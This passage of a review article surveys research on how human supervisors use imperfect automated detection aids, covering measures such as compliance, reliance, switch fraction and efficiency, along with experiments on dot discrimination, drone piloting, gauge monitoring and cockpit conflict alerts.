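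A measure of over-reliance on a detection aid also combines two very different errors, acting on a false alarm and doing nothing after a miss. A screener who acts on ten false alarms may have the same score as one who lets through ten bombs that the aid missed.

### Compliance, reliance and the unaided baseline

Compliance and reliance rates keep alarms and silences apart:

compliance rate = alarms after which the supervisor says "signal" / all alarms

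reliance rate = silences after which the supervisor says "nothing there" / all silences

Neither rate separates following the aid from happening to agree with it. The supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 would often give the same answer as the detector from Schuler's table, even without seeing its output, because both respond to the same signals.

| | Never sees the aid | Uses the aid ideally |
|---|---|---|
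| Compliance rate | 46% | 60% |
| Reliance rate | 75% | 89% |
| Agreement rate | 59% | 73% |

A compliance rate of 60 percent thus reflects an influence of only 14 percentage points. To measure this influence, an experimenter needs to know what the supervisor would have said without the aid. The baseline can come from a separate group, from the same people in an earlier block of trials, or from the answer people give on each case before they see the aid's advice. Mishra and colleagues gave all their participants advice, so their results show how often people agreed with the AI but not how often it changed their answers.

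A compliance rate alone may not show whether a supervisor cross-checked the alarms. Suppose 57 of 100 alarms are true. One supervisor acts on 57 alarms picked at random, and another checks all 100 and acts on the true ones. Both have a compliance rate of 57 percent, but the first catches only about 32 of the 57 threats. Schuler therefore separately counts how often supervisors follow an alarm without checking it (blind compliance), cross-check it, or ignore it outright. Dividing each count by the number of alarms gives three rates that add up to 1. The same method works for silences.

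Averages can still hide differences between participants. If half the participants follow every alarm and half follow none, the mean compliance rate is 50 percent, though no participant follows half the alarms. Schuler also counted how many participants used each strategy in each quarter of the experiment, which would reveal such a split.

### Changes of mind

In a two-step design, the supervisor answers alone, then sees the aid's output and may revise the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the design to psychological research on human advice, where a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor". Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step design.

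The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to match the aid's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures it as a share of cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first, while Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions. If someone initially disagrees with the aid in 40 of 100 cases and switches in 10 of them, the switch fraction is 25 percent by the first definition and 10 percent by the second.

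When answers are numbers, such as the estimated probability of a threat, researchers can measure partial changes too:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A supervisor who moves from 30 to 50 percent after an aid reports 80 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

A yes/no disagreement always has one right side, so there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names as follows.

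| First answer | Aid | Supervisor keeps first answer | Supervisor switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise following and overriding. Relative AI reliance is how often the supervisor switches to the aid's answer when only the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the supervisor keeps their own answer when only they were right. The ratios exclude cases where both gave the same answer, because nobody can tell whether the aid influenced the supervisor. They also exclude cases where both are wrong and the supervisor stays wrong, which the older measure would count as over-reliance.

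*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* gives 1 as the optimal value of both ratios, but a supervisor with imperfect evidence cannot reasonably be expected to reach 1 on both. In 10,000 cases, the example supervisor and detector would disagree 4,142 times. The detector would be right in 1,564 of these cases, and an ideal supervisor would switch to its answer in 867 of them, for a relative AI reliance of 0.55. The supervisor's first answer would be right in the other 2,578, and an ideal supervisor would keep it in 2,028 of them, for a relative self-reliance of 0.79. No strategy based on the same evidence would be right more often overall, so scores well below 1 do not prove that someone used the aid badly.

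Asking for a first answer gives a baseline for each case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses it to separate how often people follow the AI in a disagreement from how well they tell good advice from bad. But supervisors then have to inspect every case, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have skipped some because the aid was silent. They may also defend an answer once they have committed to it, or change it only because they looked again. Making people answer before they see the advice is also a known technique for reducing overreliance. It is a form of "cognitive forcing", which Raees and Papangelis list among the interventions that helped. A two-step experiment may therefore find less blind following than the same aid would produce in ordinary use.

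### Shifts in criterion and effective d′

An unaided block of trials avoids these problems, at the price of a baseline that holds only on average. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, used one to measure how far people move their criterion, c, after each verdict:

compliance = c(unaided) − c(after an alarm)

reliance = c(after silence) − c(unaided)

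A value of 0 on this measure means that the aid has not moved the supervisor's criterion, and higher values mean that the supervisor gives the aid's verdict more weight. In one study, 80 students sorted faulty products from good ones by the lengths of bars in a picture, first alone and then with an aid whose PPV and NPV were both 0.7 or both 0.9. Half of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without the aid, the students had a d′ of 1.79.

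The effective d′ is the team's d′, calculated from the final answers. Researchers can compare it with the ideal d′ by calculating efficiency, which is the square of the ratio of observed to ideal d′. The ideal values below come from the calculation with two criteria, for a person with a d′ of 1.79, and not from Wiczorek and Meyer.

| Aid, feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Ideal for both | Effective d′ | Ideal d′ | Efficiency |
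|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, with | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| 0.7, without | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| 0.9, with | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 77% |
| 0.9, without | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 50% |

With the better aid and no feedback, people moved their criteria too little and performed much worse than they could have. With the weaker aid and feedback, the average shifts were close to ideal, yet participants did worse than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that these participants should have ignored the aid, because it could not increase their sensitivity. Ignoring it would have improved their performance, but an ideal supervisor would have gained a little from using it. Perhaps the participants did worse because their criteria varied from case to case, or because they looked at the pictures less carefully once they had help. The average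 shift and the effective d′ are not enough to tell which.

Douer and Meyer measure something else, namely how much of the decision is the supervisor's own. They divide the uncertainty that remains about the supervisor's answers once the aid's verdicts are known by the total uncertainty about those answers:

human share = H(answer | verdict) / H(answer)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A supervisor who always follows the aid has a share of 0, and the ideal supervisor in the running example has a share of 0.79. A high share doesn't show that a supervisor decides well, since one who answers by coin toss would have a share of 1.

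### Response time, gaze and second tasks

Response times can show that an aid influenced people even when their answers do not. Researchers subtract the time people take with an aid from the time they take without one, often using only correct answers. A supervisor who responds faster after alarms is probably checking less themselves. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the supervisor may be cross-checking, doubting the alarm or busy with something else.

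Eye trackers record how often and how long people look at the aid or at the raw evidence. This is especially useful for studying reliance, because a supervisor who does nothing while the aid is silent leaves no other trace. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which an aid with many misses led people to glance more often at the monitored task while the aid was silent. Patton also cites Zhang and Yang, who found that a heavier workload left trust and reliance unchanged but shortened the time people spent looking at the automated task. However, an eye tracker cannot show whether people understood what they were looking at.

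If supervisors have a second task, such as keeping a marker on a moving target, their score on it indirectly measures how much attention the aid frees up. Someone who doubts the aid when it gives no alert may keep inspecting the evidence and track badly, even if their detection answers don't change. But the tracking score also depends on skill and on how the experimenter rewards each task. Schuler's participants accepted some loss of detection accuracy to spend more time tracking. Detection scores alone would have made this look like poor use of the aid, so Schuler also recorded the time spent on the tracking display and the total score.

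### Trust questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate an aid, using anything from a single question to a long questionnaire. On average, these ratings correlate only weakly with people's behaviour, though researchers have often treated the two as interchangeable. Patton collected published correlations between them and found a weighted average of 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in dependence. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from only six people, and correlations were weak in larger samples. Among 98 participants in X-ray screening research by Huegli and colleagues, correlations between trust and both compliance and reliance ranged from −0.22 to 0.20.

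Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise report a low average correlation between trust and dependence across people. They add that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A designer who judged an improvement by questionnaires alone would probably overestimate its effect on behaviour.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 military aviators in a simulator with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it, but the type of task and the workload did. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

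Other experiments do find a link between trust and behavior. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, trust after training correlated with later reliance (r = 0.31), though not with compliance. Differences in the quality of the aid may explain some of this correlation, because it pools people who had a better aid with people who had a worse one, and those with the better aid both trusted it more and relied on it more. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it, and operators who trusted it more monitored it less. Patton's average correlation between trust and eye movements (−0.31) is consistent with this, but it is based on three correlations from two small studies.

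These findings are easier to reconcile if trust and use both change with the quality of the automation. They can then rise and fall together even if the people who trust the automation most are not the ones who use it most. Patton cites several studies in which trust partly explained the effect of reliability on dependence. A trust questionnaire may therefore help explain why an aid's users changed their behaviour, but it is a poor way to identify which users follow the aid too much.

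### Choosing a measure

| Question about the supervisor | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often does the final answer match the aid's? | Agreement rate |
| Does the supervisor accept wrong verdicts or reject correct ones? | Over-reliance and under-reliance |
| Does the supervisor treat alarms and silences differently? | Compliance and reliance rates, against an unaided baseline |
| Does the supervisor follow the aid without looking? | Blind following and cross-checking rates |
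| Does the advice change the supervisor's mind, and for the better? | Switch fraction, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance |
| How much weight does the supervisor give the aid? | Shift in criterion, or weight of advice for numerical answers |
| How close do the supervisor and the aid come to their best possible result? | Effective d′ and efficiency |
| How much of the decision is the supervisor's own? | Human share |
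| Does the supervisor keep watch while the aid is silent? | Gaze |
| Does the aid save time or free attention for other work? | Response time and second-task performance |
| What does the supervisor think of the aid? | Trust questionnaire |

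## Experiments in which detection is the only task

In the simplest experiments with detection aids, participants see a series of images, each with the aid's classification, and decide whether a signal is present. They have no other task and looking at an image takes only a moment, so if they do worse than an ideal supervisor would, lack of time cannot be the reason. They either gave the aid the wrong weight or looked less carefully because they had help.

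### A 93 percent reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments of this kind with 113 people, using images of blue and orange dots. Each dot had a 52 percent chance of being orange in an "orange" image and a 48 percent chance in a "blue" one. Participants imagined they were geologists sorting two strains of a mineral that looked almost the same. The experimenters told them that the aid was right 93 percent of the time and that they were free to disagree with it. The aid's answer appeared for one second before the image, which stayed on the screen until the participant responded. Participants got feedback after every response. After some practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid.

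Participants were right about 84 percent of the time alone and about 90 percent with the aid, but they would have been right 93 percent of the time if they had repeated the aid's verdict without looking at the image.

Bartlett and McCarley then used each person's unaided d′ to calculate how well seven rules for combining the person's judgement with the aid's would have worked. The rules were optimal weighting, the contingent criterion model, the cruder rules already described, and one under which the pair reports a signal if either member does. Across all three experiments, the predictions differed from participants' actual performance as follows.

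| Rule | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | +0.92 |
| Contingent criterion, ideally set | +0.69 |
| Signal if either says so | +0.46 |
| Best decides | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 |

Participants clearly beat only the coin-flip rule. Their efficiency was a little over 60 percent relative to the best possible use of a yes/no verdict. Their performance was closest to what probability matching predicts, which here means siding with the aid in 93 percent of disagreements, but they overrode the aid much too often to have been following that rule. Bartlett and McCarley therefore recommend probability matching only as a rough way for designers to predict how well people will perform with an aid.

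In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". At a rating of 2.14, the odds that the aid was right were about 600 to 1. At a rating of 0.2, it was right only about 65 percent of the time. About 14 percent of trials had ratings below 0.5, and those trials contained two-thirds of the aid's mistakes. A participant who used their own judgement on those trials and accepted the aid's answer on all the others would have been right about 95.5 percent of the time.

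Participants knew only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. They got feedback on every trial but do not seem to have used it to learn more. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with ratings, and by 0.55 in the one without. Rewarding correct answers with points in the third experiment made no clear difference either.

A bare number may have been hard to use, but people also used the aid inefficiently in every other format that Bartlett and McCarley tested in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*. Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, lists these formats as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, verbal descriptions, and verbal descriptions combined with a spatial display.

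The same result has also been found in tasks less artificial than the dots. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it with a simulated security check. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), participants compared faces with an aid, and their performance was again closest to the least efficient rules.

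*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reported that teams of a person and an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of people. One difference is that two people can tell each other how sure they are. Wiczorek and Meyer describe an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs performed better when they talked, even without feedback, although pairs of unequal ability still did worse than their better member. However, the aid in the dot experiments also gave a confidence rating, and participants made little use of it. They may find a colleague's hesitation easier to interpret than a rating, but these experiments did not test that.

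### Why efficiency falls as the aid improves

Most of this research is about aids that are right less than 93 percent of the time. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. Only the 85 and 96 percent aids improved performance. Yet people used the 60 percent aid with nearly ideal efficiency, and their efficiency fell as the aid improved.

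It sounds as if people become worse at using an aid when it becomes more helpful. But efficiency compares people with an ideal, and the ideal rises steeply with the quality of the aid. Suppose someone has a d′ of 2, which makes them right 84.1 percent of the time alone when signals are present in half of all cases. An ideal supervisor would move the criterion by 0.2 in response to the 60 percent aid, by 0.87 in response to the 85 percent aid and by 1.59 in response to the 96 percent aid. If this person instead always moves it by 0.4, the results are:

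| Accuracy of the aid | Ideal use | Same shift of 0.4 for every aid | Repeating the aid's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.6% | 84.2% | 60% |
| 85% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 85% |
| 96% | 96.6% | 91.1% | 96% |

Supervisors become more accurate as the aid improves, but by less than they could. With the 60 percent aid, even an ideal supervisor gains only half a percentage point, which is consistent with an experiment that found no gain. Near-ideal efficiency with such an aid takes no skill, because someone who ignored it would score almost as well as the ideal supervisor.

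In this example, underusing a moderately reliable aid loses less than two percentage points of accuracy. The loss is much greater for someone who finds the task harder. A person with a d′ of 1 is right 69 percent of the time alone and could be right 85.5 percent of the time by using the 85 percent aid ideally. With a shift of 0.4, they are right only 77.5 percent of the time.

*Leaving money on the table* (2026) tested both effects with 127 participants, varying task difficulty and the aid's reliability between participants. Participants always fell short of the ideal, and did so most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should depend on the aid more in both situations, and the study concludes that they don't increase their dependence enough.

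### What people do after seeing the aid err

Participants in the dot experiments knew from the start that the aid would make mistakes. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied people who had to find this out. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first they considered their automated aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

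Students who were told why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. So the explanation didn't help them tell good aids from bad ones, which makes sense because someone can know why an aid makes mistakes without knowing how often it makes them.

The same group had published three experiments with nearly 275 students in 2002, comparing automated aids with human ones. Students tended to rely on themselves. They rated automated aids above human aids in questionnaires, but were more likely to disuse the automated ones when making decisions. Dzindolet's group explained this with a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will always be right. People expect occasional mistakes from another person, but an error by a machine shocks them.

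This could partly explain why pairs of people outperform people with aids, but it can't fully explain disuse. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that the aid would be wrong 7 percent of the time, so they had no reason to expect perfection, and they still gave the aid too little weight.

### Does an aid save time?

An aid that barely improves accuracy might still be useful if it made decisions faster. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, looked for this effect with a measure called the capacity coefficient. It compares how quickly people answer with and without an aid, using the whole spread of response times instead of only the average:

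C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid / ln F(t) with the aid

F(t) is the share of their answers that people have given by time t. If people give 50 percent of their answers within 600 milliseconds without the aid and 60 percent with it, C is 0.69 / 0.51, or about 1.36. A value above 1 means the aid speeds people up, a value of 1 means it makes no difference, and a value below 1 means it slows them down.

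In the first experiment, 36 students decided whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Each completed three sessions of 400 trials: one without an aid, one with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, and one with an aid that was right 50 percent of the time, which made it useless. The coefficient generally did not differ reliably from 1, even when the aid was right. When an aid was wrong about an easy shape, it slowed people down. The better aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes by only a percentage point or two.

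Participants took some account of the aids' quality. They were more accurate when the 82 percent aid was right than when it was wrong, but whether the 50 percent aid was right made no reliable difference to their accuracy. Even so, they answered more slowly with the useless aid than when they worked alone.

In the second experiment, another 36 students saw trials with the good aid, the useless aid and no aid, mixed in random order. The good aid again improved accuracy on difficult shapes, but both aids slowed people down, and wrong verdicts from either aid reduced the capacity coefficient. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who could not easily keep track of which aid was which judged each verdict on its own instead of judging the aids.

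The first experiment may underestimate how much people depended on the aid, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four participants who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. They took these scores as a sign of disengagement, but someone who paid close attention to the aid and deferred to it would get the same scores.

### Confidence and feedback

A common theory is that people follow an aid if they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise follow their own judgment. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this theory in their simulated factory. After working alone, the 80 students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 out of 5 on average. After training with an aid, students with the better aid rated their trust in it at 3.35, and students with the weaker aid rated theirs at 2.53.

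The students had about as much confidence in themselves as in the better aid, although the aid was more sensitive (its d′ was 2.6 and theirs was 1.79). Students who were more confident in themselves did not use the aids less, even though this kind of misjudgement seems likely to lead to disuse. Students with the weaker aid trusted it less than themselves, so the theory predicts that they would work alone, but they still followed it to some extent.

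Feedback after each decision helped only with the better aid, and even then students did slightly worse than if they had always followed it. Students' trust in the aid didn't rise and their confidence went up instead of down, so feedback did not work by changing their attitudes as expected. The confidence rating is hard to interpret, however, because by then students were rating decisions they had made with the aid.

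### Why people underuse good aids

An explanation of disuse has to cover both what people do with the aid's verdict and why. Bartlett and McCarley compared two accounts of what people do. In one, people shift their criterion in the right direction after each verdict, but not far enough. In the other, people reach their own answer, and when it differs from the aid's, they defer to the aid on some trials and keep their own answer on the rest, regardless of how confident they are in it.

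The two accounts fitted the dot experiments equally well. In the first, participants moved their criterion by 0.54 after one of the aid's verdicts and 0.60 after the other, about half the ideal shift of 1.19. In the second, participants were spread evenly from those who almost never deferred to the aid to those who almost always did. Bartlett and McCarley preferred the first account because they doubted that people would show no common tendency. The first account also matches older findings that people adjust their criterion too little when signals become rarer or payoffs change.

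Small criterion shifts probably don't fully explain participants' accuracy. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that participants who made half the ideal shift would have been right about 92 or 93 percent of the time, instead of the 90 percent they achieved. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, had people judge from numerical readings whether a signal was present, in an easier and a harder version of the task. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people sometimes shift their criterion and sometimes defer to the aid.

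Evidence-accumulation models use response times to study how people make decisions. They assume that a person gathers evidence for each possible answer over time and gives the first answer for which the evidence reaches a threshold. *Automated Decision Aids: When Are They Advisors and When Do They Take Control of Human Decision Making?* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2023) fitted such a model to people's judgments of whether aircraft were on conflicting courses. With an aid that was right 75 percent of the time, participants mainly treated its verdict as advice that affected how they processed the evidence on the display. With a 95 percent aid, they also counted the verdict itself as evidence, and those who did so more also trusted the aid more. These results suggest that a moderately reliable aid mostly influences how people judge the evidence on the display, while a very reliable one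 can partly replace that evidence.

The dot experiments can't show whether people give a good aid too little weight because they distrust it or because they are overconfident in their own evidence. Participants' shift would be half the ideal size if they treated an aid that was right 93 percent of the time as if it were right only about 78 percent of the time. It would be the same size if they judged the aid correctly but thought their own evidence was twice as strong as it was.

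In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants checked whether statements were true or false and reported how likely each was to be true, sometimes with an AI's estimate and sometimes without. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI alone. By comparing reports made with and without the estimate, Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but their own evidence too much. At least 7.7 percent of their wrong answers came from errors in combining the two sources. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of their own evidence.

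This result is compatible with Wiczorek and Meyer's, even though they no longer consider overconfidence the main cause of disuse. They found that the more confident students were not the ones who used the aid least. But if everyone overrated their own evidence by about the same amount, confidence would not correlate with use of the aid, even if overconfidence reduced everyone's use of it. A single rating on a five-point scale may also be a poor measure of how much weight someone gives to what they see.

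Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people see the work as a team effort and want to contribute, whether or not their contribution helps. They cite research on advice between people in which even experts accepted about 20 percent of the advice novices gave them, while novices accepted no more than 40 percent of the advice they were offered. The idea would explain why people override a machine they know is better. It explains less convincingly why students used the weaker aid, since an ideal supervisor would also have given that aid some weight. Wiczorek and Meyer proposed the idea after seeing their results, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment, for example one that varies who is responsible for the decision.

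People may also want to save effort. Bartlett and McCarley suggest this as a reason why participants ignored the ratings, which they would have had to read, remember and interpret on every trial. But it can't explain why participants overrode the aid so often, because copying the aid would have been the easiest strategy.

The best-supported account is that people usually shift their decision criterion in the right direction in response to the aid, but not far enough, and on some trials simply defer to it. The most likely cause of this underuse is that people overrate their own evidence. However, the direct support for that explanation comes from a single fact-checking task, and earlier work by Agarwal and others attributed the underuse to too little confidence in the AI.

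### Rare signals, fatigue and stakes

Signals were about as common as harmless cases in the dot and factory experiments. When signals are rare, most alarms are false even if the aid is good. A supervisor who does not adjust enough for this would comply with too many alarms, which is the opposite of disuse. These experiments cannot show whether supervisors do this.

The sessions lasted about an hour or less, and most participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. A supervisor on a long shift may be tired and may never find out about a miss. Wiczorek and Meyer's results without feedback suggest that a lack of feedback would make people use a good aid even less, but fatigue could instead make them more likely to accept whatever the aid indicates.

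Participants in these experiments lost a few points or had a slightly smaller chance of winning a lottery when they made mistakes. It is unclear how higher stakes would affect their reliance on the aid. In the research on advice between people, participants took more advice when the task was important. However, Zhang and colleagues describe a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people used an automated aid more when the experimenters labelled the task difficult, but relied more on themselves when the difficult task also carried a higher reward.

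The students also gained little by copying the aid instead of looking for themselves. They had to sit through every trial anyway and had no other task that needed their attention. A pilot does have a reason to depend on an aid, because it lets them look away from the traffic display to fly the aircraft.

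## Experiments in which supervisors have other work to do

When a pilot can look away from the traffic display until an alert sounds, the aid affects where the pilot's attention goes as well as what the pilot decides. A miss can then go unnoticed for as long as the pilot is looking elsewhere, and a false alarm interrupts the flying even if the pilot recognises it as false at a glance.

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, so that supervisors take longer to leave their other work after an alarm, or don't leave it at all. Misses should reduce reliance, so that supervisors keep checking the raw evidence while the aid is silent and do worse at their other work. If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should not make supervisors check the evidence during silence, and misses should not slow their responses to alarms.

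### Where pilots look while the aid is silent

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone. The pilots flew to a series of targets and answered questions about each one, such as which weapons stood beside a building. On the way, they searched a camera image for small camouflaged targets and watched gauges for system failures, which occurred ten times.

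One group had no help with the gauges, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. Two more groups had alerts that Wickens and colleagues rated 60 percent reliable. One of these alerts made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
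| Time looking at the camera image | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Time looking at the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The first three rows describe quiet periods, when the pilots were only flying and searching. Pilots with the perfect aid could trust that no alarm meant no failure, so they spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as pilots without an aid, and more time looking at the camera image. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges even more than pilots without an aid, yet they detected far fewer failures while inspecting a target.

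False alarms had their largest effect on how pilots responded to alarms. Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, even though at least two-thirds of its alarms were true. Pilots took 4.5 seconds with the perfect aid and 4 seconds with the miss-prone one. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid then spent about seven more seconds reading the gauges before they responded, which left little time because a failure lasted only 30 seconds.

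The results so far fit Meyer's distinction. But pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid also looked at the gauges when it was silent about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid did, even though the false-alarm-prone aid missed only one failure. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the aid in general. The groups were small, and some of the differences in the table, including those in targets found, could be due to chance.

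In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) reported two similar drone experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with worse performance on system failures, and misses were associated with worse performance on the other tasks. They concluded that compliance and reliance are "relatively independent of each other".

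### Aids that make only one kind of error

The drone experiments were not a strong test of independence, because participants saw only two or three errors of each kind and the measures of their other work were not very sensitive. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) therefore gave 32 students a simpler pair of tasks and exposed them to many more errors. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To detect a failure, they had to add two readings and compare the sum with a permitted range, which changed every 30 seconds.

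Each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. One aid made 32 false alarms and no misses, and another made 32 misses and no false alarms. Each aid was right in 48 trials, or 60 percent. The students knew which kind of error their aid made.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Only false alarms | Only misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | – | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| NPV | – | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
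| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Detection d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

(The printed text swaps the tracking errors for no aid and the perfect aid, which contradicts its own statement that the perfect aid seemed to help.)

Students whose aid missed some failures but never gave false alarms behaved as Meyer's distinction predicts. They tracked worse than students with the perfect aid because they were watching the gauge, and they caught 95 percent of the failures that the aid missed. When the aid sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid, so the misses had not reduced their compliance.

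Students whose aid erred only by giving false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms. They also accepted 35 percent of the false ones, although they had at least 18 seconds to check. More surprisingly, they tracked badly even before the aid had sounded. This aid never missed a failure, so an ideal supervisor would have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. These students had the highest tracking error of the four groups, although the difference in tracking error between the two 60 percent aids was not statistically reliable. They would also have detected failures better without the aid.

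Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage than misses, because false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance. A designer who considered only this result would raise the alarm threshold.

### The same alert with a lower threshold

Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments suggest the opposite. Two groups of 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box and clicked on any aircraft they thought would come too close. The experimenters asked them to give the joystick task slightly more priority. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. The alert classified 60 of 80 aircraft correctly in both experiments, and only its threshold differed between them.

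| | Neutral threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct rejections | 24 | 18 |
| PPV | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| NPV | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Tracking error | 274 | 245 |
| Pilots' detection d′ | 1.89 | 3.38 |

(The counts are for the ordinary two-level alert, while the last two rows also include sessions with a three-level version. For the lower threshold, Wickens and Colcombe's text has 40 conflicts where their table has 46. With 40, the PPV would be 0.69 and the NPV 0.86.)

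Lowering the threshold reduced PPV by six points, which made alarms slightly less believable, and raised NPV by eleven, which made silence considerably more believable. If compliance follows PPV and reliance follows NPV, the pilots should have become a little slower to respond to alarms and much more willing to look away from the traffic during silence. Tracking error fell by about 11 percent, which fits this prediction. The additional alarms did not cancel the benefit, although spoken alarms seemed to disturb tracking slightly at the lower threshold but not at the neutral one.

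The evidence for a cry-wolf effect was weaker. Pilots took about nine seconds to respond in both experiments. The lower threshold slowed them by about a second when the joystick task was easy, but not when it was hard. Wickens and Colcombe also compared pilots' response times to conflicts the alert caught and conflicts it missed. On this measure, pilots with the two-level alert relied more when the threshold was lower. They also complied more, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

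The rise in the pilots' d′ from 1.89 to 3.38 is hard to explain, as Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge. The alert had a d′ of only about 1.5. Even if pilots combined its output perfectly with their own evidence, they would need a d′ of at least √(3.38² − 1.54²) = 3.0 from the traffic display alone to reach 3.38. The same calculation for the neutral threshold gives only 1.3. The pilots with the lower threshold must have got much more out of the display, either because they looked at it more carefully or because they were already better at the task. The two groups had similar flying experience, but they took part in separate experiments, and pilots were not randomly assigned to the thresholds. A difference in ability between the groups could also explain part of the tracking result.

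A lower threshold thus seemed to help in the cockpit, while false alarms did the most harm in the gauge experiment. But only 28 percent of alarms were false in the cockpit, compared with 44 percent in the gauge experiment, where students also had to do mental arithmetic to check each alarm. Wickens and Colcombe warned against applying their result to alerts with a PPV well below 0.5, for which they expected a stronger cry-wolf effect.

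### Responding to some alarms and ignoring others

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms with PPVs of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Most participants matched probabilities, meaning they responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. Only about one in ten responded all-or-nothing, acting on every alarm when the PPV was 0.75 or ignoring every alarm when it was 0.25.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. At a PPV of 0.3, someone who responds to a random 30 percent of alarms is right 58 percent of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 70 percent of the time.

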